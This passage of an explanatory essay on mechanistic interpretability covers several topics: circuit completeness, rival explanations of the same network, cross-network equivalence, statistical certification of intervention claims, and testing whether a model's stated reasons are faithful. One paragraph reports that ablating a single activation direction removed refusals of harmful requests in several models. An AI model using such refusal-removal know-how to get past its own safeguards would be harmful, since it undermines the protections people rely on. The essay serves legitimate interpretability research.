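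Here *m* measures performance, averaged over inputs. *M* is the full model, *C* the circuit alone, *C̄* the model without the circuit, and ∅ the model with every component disabled. For a perfect circuit, "kept" is 1 because the circuit keeps all the performance, and "left" is 0 because none remains in the model without it.

In the network that copies its input to both A and B, the circuit containing only A scores 1 on both measures, because B still passes on the input when A is removed. The criterion therefore rules out the stated reason "only A mattered", as the earlier intervention on B also did.

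The same scores can count against a correct circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes that other components may compensate when researchers remove a circuit. If a backup takes over only after the removal, the "left" score will be high even though the intact model never relied on the backup.

A low "left" score can also be too easy to get. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared several methods of finding circuits for individual prompts. The circuits differed in how well they worked alone, but removing them left uniformly little behind. On two sets of exam questions, what remained scored about 0.1–0.2, roughly the same as random circuits. The paper takes this as evidence that its circuits are necessary. But if removing a poor circuit does as much damage as removing a good one, the test barely helps to choose between them.

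Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a much stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model must respond the same way when researchers remove any group of the circuit's components from both. A circuit of 20 components has 2²⁰, or about a million, such groups. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes this kind of completeness as the closest available proxy for whether a circuit runs the model's algorithm, but says it is computationally intractable to check.

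Completeness also conflicts with sparsity. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how a model learns labels from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the margin in favour of the right answer. With 110 more heads, the circuit did better than the intact model. The researchers call the larger circuit complete within the relevant layers, though they tested it only at the position where the model answers and left the rest of the prompt's processing intact. Its better performance is also a reason for caution, because it suggests that some of the omitted heads normally suppress the right answer.

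Alice's and Bob's explanations both use all three hidden neurons, so neither omits anything and this criterion can't distinguish them. It narrows down where the computation happens, but not which algorithm the network uses. In the expert case, the location may be enough. If the path that carries the expert's verdict affects the answer, a circuit without that path should fail the criterion, and the claim that the expert made no difference should be rejected too.

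### Agreement between several tests

Méloux and colleagues also recommend a broader approach that requires an explanation to satisfy many different criteria. They take it from Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), whose *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a mechanism at four levels: the task, the algorithm, the basic operations that carry it out, and the parts of the network that perform those operations.

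Their example is recalling that the capital of France is Paris. A possible algorithm raises the scores of words associated with "France" and of words associated with "capital", combines them, and picks the highest. The basic operation might be recognising a pattern and retrieving the information stored with it, and researchers can look for neurons that work this way. Each level constrains the others, so an algorithm that needs an operation the network can't perform is ruled out, even if it gives the right answers.

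Vilas and colleagues also ask for *severe* tests, which are very likely to expose a wrong explanation. They recommend trying each method on systems whose design is known, comparing the predictions with those for untrained networks, and testing plausible rivals. The search with non-linear maps that reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models was not a severe test.

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from a result to a claim about a mechanism, plus one about measurement that applies throughout. Applied to Alice and Bob, they give:

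| Principle | Question to answer | Alice's and Bob's readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | Does the result depend on the method? | Yes. Swapping whole neurons supports only Bob; swapping sums of neurons supports both |
| 1. Explanatory object | Are neurons the right unit, or something larger? | Open. Bob's variables fit separate neurons; Alice's don't |
| 2. Use | Does the network use the information? | Yes, under both readings |
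| 3. Role | What operation does each part perform? | The two accounts predict the same effects |
| 4. Organisation | How do the parts depend on each other? | Two variables feed the output neuron under both |
| 5. Invariance | What stays the same in other conditions or networks? | One network can't show this |

The principles are more useful when rival accounts predict different results. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember, during a delay, which movement to make. Activity in both halves of a brain region predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. The results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing one half alone could not have shown where the recovery came from. Hu and colleagues offer the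 principles as a conceptual proposal and do not test whether following them reduces mistakes.

Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when the tests can fail separately. Suppose a true explanation and a false one are equally probable at the start, and the true one is three times as likely to pass each test. Passing three independent tests raises the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If the tests share a flaw, so that any explanation that passes one passes them all, three passes raise the odds only to 3 to 1, or 75%. For Alice and Bob, a true explanation is no more likely than a false one to pass any interchange intervention, so repeating these tests doesn't change the odds.

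Tests can also give conflicting results, as zeroing and swapping did for the neurons Yavuz studied in the capitals task. Such a conflict can rule out some explanations of what the neurons do without changing where they are.

### Does another network share the explanation?

An explanation may also gain support if it holds in other networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, presents a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it.

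They call a network an *implementation* of an algorithm if the algorithm explains it under one of the permitted alignment maps. Two algorithms are *interpretively equivalent* if they have the same implementations. For approximate equivalence, the distance between the two sets of implementations, *I*₁ and *I*₂, must be small:

$$d(I_1,I_2)=\max\Big(\sup_{F\in I_1}\inf_{G\in I_2} d(F,G),\ \sup_{G\in I_2}\inf_{F\in I_1} d(F,G)\Big)$$

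This distance is the largest gap between any implementation in either set and its nearest counterpart in the other. For example, if one algorithm's implementations were points at 0 and 1 on a line and the other's were at 0 and 3, the distance would be 2, because the point at 3 is 2 away from its nearest counterpart at 1.

By this definition, Alice's and Bob's algorithms are not equivalent. Two smaller XOR networks, each with two hidden neurons, show why:

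| A | B | Network 1: "A alone", "B alone" | Network 2: "at least one", "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The output is the sum of the two neurons in network 1 and their difference in network 2. Network 1 has the same hidden activations when both inputs are on as when neither is, so its hidden layer can't encode whether both are on. In network 2, the hidden activations are the same whichever input is on alone, so they can't encode which one it is. Each network implements only one of the algorithms, so Alice and Bob disagree about more than notation. Their own network implements both, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Sun and Toneva equate such overlaps between sets of implementations with the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found.

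To compare two actual networks, they make variants of each by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, on the assumption that the algorithm survives. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The measure of closeness is how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, the network's own variant should win only about half the time. With two comparisons in each of *n* rounds, and *s* wins for the networks' own variants, the score is

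$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

In 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. Ten wins give a score of 1, 18 give 0.2 and 20 give 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and check the result and two that look for duplicates. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms.

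Sun and Toneva also applied the method to the name task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and they could not explain why.

Suppose one of the list-checking networks could output the reason "I sorted the numbers", and the rival reason was "I looked for duplicates". Both algorithms give the same outputs, but researchers could build reference networks for each and see which group the network resembles. This would narrow down which algorithm the network runs, but not where in the network it runs. However, the networks in the experiment had all been built to run one of the six algorithms. An ordinary trained network might run a different one, in which case neither group of reference networks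 would explain it.

Sun and Toneva concede that equivalence alone doesn't identify an interpretation, so someone still has to interpret one of the two networks. The result also depends on which alignment maps are permitted, because with unrestricted maps every algorithm for the task has the same implementations. A network may also use an algorithm that no other network uses, so failing to find that algorithm elsewhere wouldn't show that the stated reason is false.

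### Training networks that have fewer explanations

Developers can also try to train networks so that fewer explanations fit them. Srinivas proposes this by analogy with gradients, which measure how much an output changes when the input changes slightly. Two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. The functions 0 and sin(1000π*x*) are equal whenever *x* is a multiple of 0.001, but at *x* = 0 the first has a gradient of 0 and the second has a gradient of about 3,142. Requiring the model to be smooth excludes the second function. Srinivas hopes similar constraints will make internal features less arbitrary, but leaves open which ones would work.

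In small networks, training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of acceptable explanations more than encouraging sparsity did, but neither reliably produced a unique explanation. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the training inputs, the number of valid circuits fell but the total number of interpretations rose. A change in training can therefore narrow down where a computation happens while increasing the number of algorithms that could describe it.

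A more specific aim, suggested by the two-neuron networks, is to train a model to discard the information that a rival reason requires. Each network's hidden layer does this, which makes one of the rival reasons false under any alignment map, however complex. The theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues doesn't apply to these networks, because it assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable. Training a language model to discard information in this way would be hard, because a detail that is irrelevant to the next word may matter for a later one.

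Training a model for interpretability changes the model instead of interpreting the existing one. If Alice and Bob disagree about a network with three hidden neurons, training another with two doesn't tell them who was right about the original. Likewise, a company can't check a model it has already released by training a different one. This is less of a problem when developers plan ahead, because they can release the model they trained for interpretability and check that model's stated reasons. The extra training is worthwhile if it leaves fewer of those reasons undecided, even if the model works differently from its predecessor.

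### More likely to be true, or only more convenient?

Requiring completeness and severe tests helps rule out false explanations, because an explanation that omits a working component or makes a false prediction is wrong about the network. Preferring short explanations needs a further argument that they are more likely to be true.

Gauderis and colleagues discuss the *weak principle of explanatory optimism*, a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has explanatory knowledge. If it holds, a simple reading is more likely to match what the network does. Their theorems don't depend on the conjecture, and Gauderis and colleagues allow researchers to adopt it as a pragmatic hope instead of a belief. If the hope is mistaken, the description will be longer than necessary. This justifies looking for simple explanations first, but not believing a model's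 stated reason because it matches one.

One could also define the true explanation as the shortest description. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes it as reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the total description length of its behaviour. This gives researchers a clear target, but the shortest description might leave out a step that took place in the computation. That matters to someone who wants to know whether a model actually carried the 1 when adding two numbers.

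A counting argument gives simplicity a better defence. There are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ descriptions of at most *L* bits. Suppose a false explanation has a 50% chance of passing each of *n* independent tests. The probability that any false explanation of that length passes them all is then less than

$$2^{L+1-n}$$

With explanations of up to 20 bits and 40 tests, the probability that any wrong explanation passes every test by luck is at most about 1 in 500,000. With explanations of up to 60 bits, this upper bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A short explanation that passes many tests is therefore unlikely to have passed by luck, but a long one may have been fitted to the results.

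The argument depends on the assumption that false explanations pass by luck. This assumption fails for Alice's and Bob's readings, because the arithmetic of the output neuron guarantees that the false one, whichever it is, passes every interchange intervention. Bob's reading may be easier to state, and it uses only whole neurons, but neither advantage makes it more probable without independent evidence that networks store their variables that way.

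## Testing one claim instead of the whole mechanism

To confirm a stated reason, researchers only need to rule out every mechanism that would make it false. This can be much easier than finding the one true explanation, because many mechanisms may share a single prediction. In the network that outputs A OR B, many mechanisms would make it false that B contributes to the output. Under all of them, changing B alone never changes the output, so the earlier intervention on B rules them all out.

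*Same behavior, different mechanism* develops this idea into a theory of which claims a finite number of experiments can establish, and how many experiments that takes.

### The nearest false alternative

In this theory, a claim is a statement that a quantity *F*, which depends on the network's mechanism, is above a threshold *c*. For example, *F* might be the share of prompts on which swapping certain activations changes the answer, and *c* might be 90%. The *falsifying mechanisms* are those for which *F* is *c* or less.

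The experimenter chooses among several actions, each of which sets up an input or an intervention and records the result. Results vary across trials because the prompts differ or the measurements are noisy, so the experimenter needs a rule for when to stop and accept the claim. For every mechanism under which the claim is false, the probability that the rule ever accepts the claim must be at most α.

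How hard this is depends on the *information distance* from the real mechanism to the nearest falsifying one:

$$D^* = \max_{w}\,\inf_{\theta'}\,\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. *P* gives the probabilities of the possible results of action *a*, and *w_a* is the share of trials spent on that action. The KL divergence measures how strongly a result favours, on average, the real mechanism over a false one. The formula finds the false mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from the real one, and the mix of actions that best distinguishes them.

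Any rule that is certain to accept a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If α is 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so a *D\** of 0.01 means at least 300 trials and a *D\** of 0.001 means at least 3,000. Roughly speaking, the evidence against the nearest false mechanism has to reach odds of 20 to 1, and each trial adds only *D\** to the logarithm of those odds.

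If *D\** is 0, no number of trials is enough. Any rule that keeps the error rate below 5% will accept the claim at most 5% of the time even when it is true, which is no better than accepting one claim in 20 at random.

Suppose the claim is that a swap works on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is 94%, establishing this takes at least 293 trials. The minimum rises to about 1,260 at 92% and about 5,230 at 91%, because halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. In two versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, two attention heads were enough to pass a 90% threshold, but the best pair succeeded on 97.5% of prompts in one model and 90.5% in the other. Establishing the claim took a median of 391 trials in the first and 72,728 in the second.

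### How a new intervention helps

Suppose the real network outputs A OR B, the only alternative is a network that ignores B, and the recorded output is wrong 10% of the time. On ordinary inputs, A and B are equal, so the two networks give the same results and *D\** is 0.

If the experimenter now sets B to 1 while the input is 0, the recorded output will be 1 in 90% of trials with the real network, but in only 10% with the alternative. The KL divergence is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76, and the minimum falls to 1.7 trials. If the experimenter used half of the trials for ordinary inputs, which don't help distinguish the two, the minimum would double to 3.4.

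*Same behavior, different mechanism* gives an example in which recording is enough. Two noisy networks, one with loops and one without, have identical output probabilities for every input after two updates, so input–output trials at that point can't distinguish them. Recording one internal unit with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time gives expected odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Recording fails in another example, where two units of a five-unit network are hidden. Each hidden unit has a number that describes how reliably it responds to its inputs. Recordings of the other three units depend only on the product of these two numbers, just as the observer in the earlier example could learn *a* + *b* but not *a*. The values 0.4 and 0.8 give exactly the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64, however long the recording lasts. Setting one hidden unit once makes the two cases differ, but by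 less than 2 percentage points in the probability of any result, so telling them apart would take many trials.

No extra intervention can settle the dispute between Alice and Bob in this way, because they describe the same network, so there is no second one to rule out. *D\** is defined only when the claim is definitely true or false of each network, so the claim has to specify which alignment maps count. If it says only that some map, however complex, aligns the network with the both-on algorithm, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues it is true of every network that computes XOR and meets their assumptions. We therefore learn nothing about such a network by establishing the claim. If the claim allows only maps that use whole neurons, it is worth testing, because it is true of some networks and false of others.

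### Audits of seven language models

*Same behavior, different mechanism* applied the theory to seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task, recalling a country's capital, and answering a multiple-choice question about an object's colour.

Each test was an interchange intervention between two prompts with different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and the same sentence about another country. It ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last token with their outputs on the second prompt. The test succeeded if the model then ranked the second prompt's answer above the first's. A typical claim was that intervening on some set of at most three heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts.

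For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated the success rates on separate prompts. Before the main test, they wrote down the claims, the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. They then ran the test on new prompts until the evidence was sufficient or the budget ran out.

They audited 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions each. They predicted, for example, that showing that two heads pass the 90% threshold for capitals in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would take about 172 interventions, and it took 132. The actual number of interventions was within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a further sample of prompts.

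All three failures involved the smallest model and a 98% threshold. The most frequently tested sets succeeded on 98.04% to 98.10% of prompts. If those were the true rates, the theoretical minimum needed to establish the claims would be about 115,000 to 730,000 interventions, and the budget was 200,000. The claims may well be true, but the success rates were too close to the threshold to establish them.

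The audits guard against trusting the top score among many candidates, which is usually partly due to luck. In GPT-2 models whose exact success rates were known, the researchers tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. Scoring every candidate and trusting the best score accepted such a claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate, and 16% of the time with 2,000. The new method accepted none in 3,600 audits. It counts only evidence collected after a candidate has been proposed, so it stays valid however the search was done.

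Another audit tested the claim that a model's activations contain a single direction whose removal prevents refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. Establishing this took 120 to 200 interventions in the five models that normally refused most such requests. With the direction removed, these models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests. The scoring counted only refusal phrases in the first 12 tokens, so it may have missed refusals that were worded differently or came later.

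### Rival circuits can remain

One example is enough to show that *some* set of heads is sufficient, even if other sets are sufficient too. The method therefore takes little work, but certifying 220 such claims did not identify 220 unique circuits.

Ruling out rivals requires testing a different claim, such as "no single head is sufficient" or "no pair is sufficient". The number of interventions needed is the sum of those needed to exclude each candidate. Testing every pair of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. The researchers certified all 118 claims of this kind that they audited, which settled the exact number of heads needed at the 90% threshold in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In five versions of GPT-2, an exhaustive check found only one sufficient pair among 10,296. This excludes rival pairs, but not larger sets that work without the pair.

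Even if only one set of heads were sufficient, that would not establish which algorithm the model uses. In the original GPT-2, the smallest sufficient set for the name task contains three heads that, in the best-known account, steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. Swapping the outputs of these three heads changes the answer, but other heads may do the copying. The audit therefore does not establish whether a stated reason such as "I picked out Mary's name and copied it" is true.

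None of the audited claims was about a stated reason, and the researchers never asked the models to explain their answers. The claims were also unusually easy to negate. "Some set succeeds more than 90% of the time" is false exactly when every set succeeds 90% of the time or less, so the researchers could describe every way the claim could be false with one number per set. It is harder to say what results to expect if a model did *not* use a cue.

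### Which assumptions should researchers disclose?

A certified claim holds only for the kinds of tests that produced the evidence. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) therefore requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions they average over. Suppose a test swaps each of an algorithm's ten variables with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.1, it swaps one variable on average, and if *p* is 0.5, it swaps five. An explanation might do well on the first test and badly on the second, and Asiaee treats success on each as a separate claim.

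Asiaee's method gives error bounds for the score of a single circuit or algorithm, and the bounds remain valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they like. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. The method then weights each result to correct for how often they chose that kind of intervention, so the final score still applies to the original mix of interventions.

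Careful statistics can't establish what the score means, though. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make causal claims must disclose their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the claim follows from the data. For instance, a high IIA supports a claim about the mechanism only if the alignment found by the search isn't spurious. Lin and Liu object that papers often report such a score as if it made the assumption unnecessary.

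A review of ten well-known interpretability papers found that none had a section dedicated to identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three did so in part, and two kept the score and the assumptions separate. Those two were mainly critiques of existing methods. One person coded the papers, which were not a random sample.

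In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no dedicated section in any paper, but they couldn't tell from this material whether the main text had one. They also found that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. They often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu think this shows how unclear the papers' statements are, but unclear coding rules could also have caused the disagreement.

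The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

- say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports the claim
- list the assumptions, with the reasons for believing them
- give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible counterexample for each main assumption
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails

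For the best-known name-task circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that swapping activations doesn't switch on a dormant one.

Lin and Liu discuss two objections to their proposal, that formal disclosure is premature in such a young field and that it could become boilerplate. They reply that the norm doesn't impose a particular theory of causation, and that reviewers should distinguish real tests from empty checklists. They would exempt papers that avoid causal language, which gives researchers a reason to write "is associated with" and let readers draw the causal conclusion. Disclosing an assumption also doesn't make it true. Economists have long stated their assumptions and, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, still argue about them. But a reader who knows the assumptions can tell which new findings would overturn the result.

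### A conditional verdict in the expert case

This hypothetical example shows what such a verdict might look like for the explanation that omits the expert. The claim is that, on questions where the model followed the expert, it uses the *record* of the expert's choice when explaining its answer. The record is the activations that encoded that choice when the model answered.

At least three kinds of mechanism would make this claim false:

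| Alternative | Intervention | Prediction if the alternative is true |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses only the question and the letter X, or rereads the expert's sentence and ignores the record | Replace the record for X with one for X′ | The explanation doesn't change |
| The explanation ignores the verdict but is sensitive to any disturbance | Make an equally disruptive edit that carries no verdict | The explanation changes as much as with the real edit |
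| The model uses only whether the expert agrees with its answer | Start with an expert who names X′ and replace the record with one for a third option, X″ | The explanation doesn't change, because the expert disagrees both times |

The experimenter could count how often the real edit moves the explanation further in the predicted direction than the control edit does. If the explanation doesn't use the verdict, this should happen no more than half the time. If the true rate is 60%, showing that it exceeds half would take at least about 149 questions. At 52%, it would take at least about 3,740, more than Eftekharizadeh's full set contains. The experimenter would run this comparison for both the change from X to X′ and the change from X′ to X″, and accept the claim only if both gave enough evidence.

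The verdict would also depend on assumptions:

| Assumption | Possible check | Verdict if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The control edit is as disruptive as the real one | Compare their effects on unrelated prompts | Undecided, because the difference might come from the disruption |
| The edit acts through pathways the model normally uses | Check whether the edited activations resemble those in ordinary runs | Undecided, because the record can change the explanation but may not normally do so |
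| The model uses the verdict in the same way whether or not the expert agrees | Compare the effects in both situations | Confirmed only for experts who disagree with the answer |
| The first word represents the whole explanation | Score longer passages | Confirmed only for the first word |

If both comparisons succeeded, the conclusion might be: "On questions of this kind where the model followed the expert, its explanations use the recorded verdict, with an error probability of at most 5%, if these four assumptions hold." This would not establish that the model used the recorded verdict in any particular explanation.

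If the comparisons failed, the claim would be undecided rather than refuted. To refute it, the experimenter would have to show the opposite, for instance that replacing the record has less than 5% of the effect of changing the expert's sentence. A different set of mechanisms would make that opposite claim false, including those that store the verdict in a form the edit misses.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment covers part of this design by fixing a rule in advance and controlling for general disturbance. But the three alternatives in the first table may not be the only ones, and an unlisted mechanism could produce the same results. Nobody seems to have described every mechanism that would make a claim about a stated reason false, and then shown that the available interventions keep *D\** above zero against all of them.
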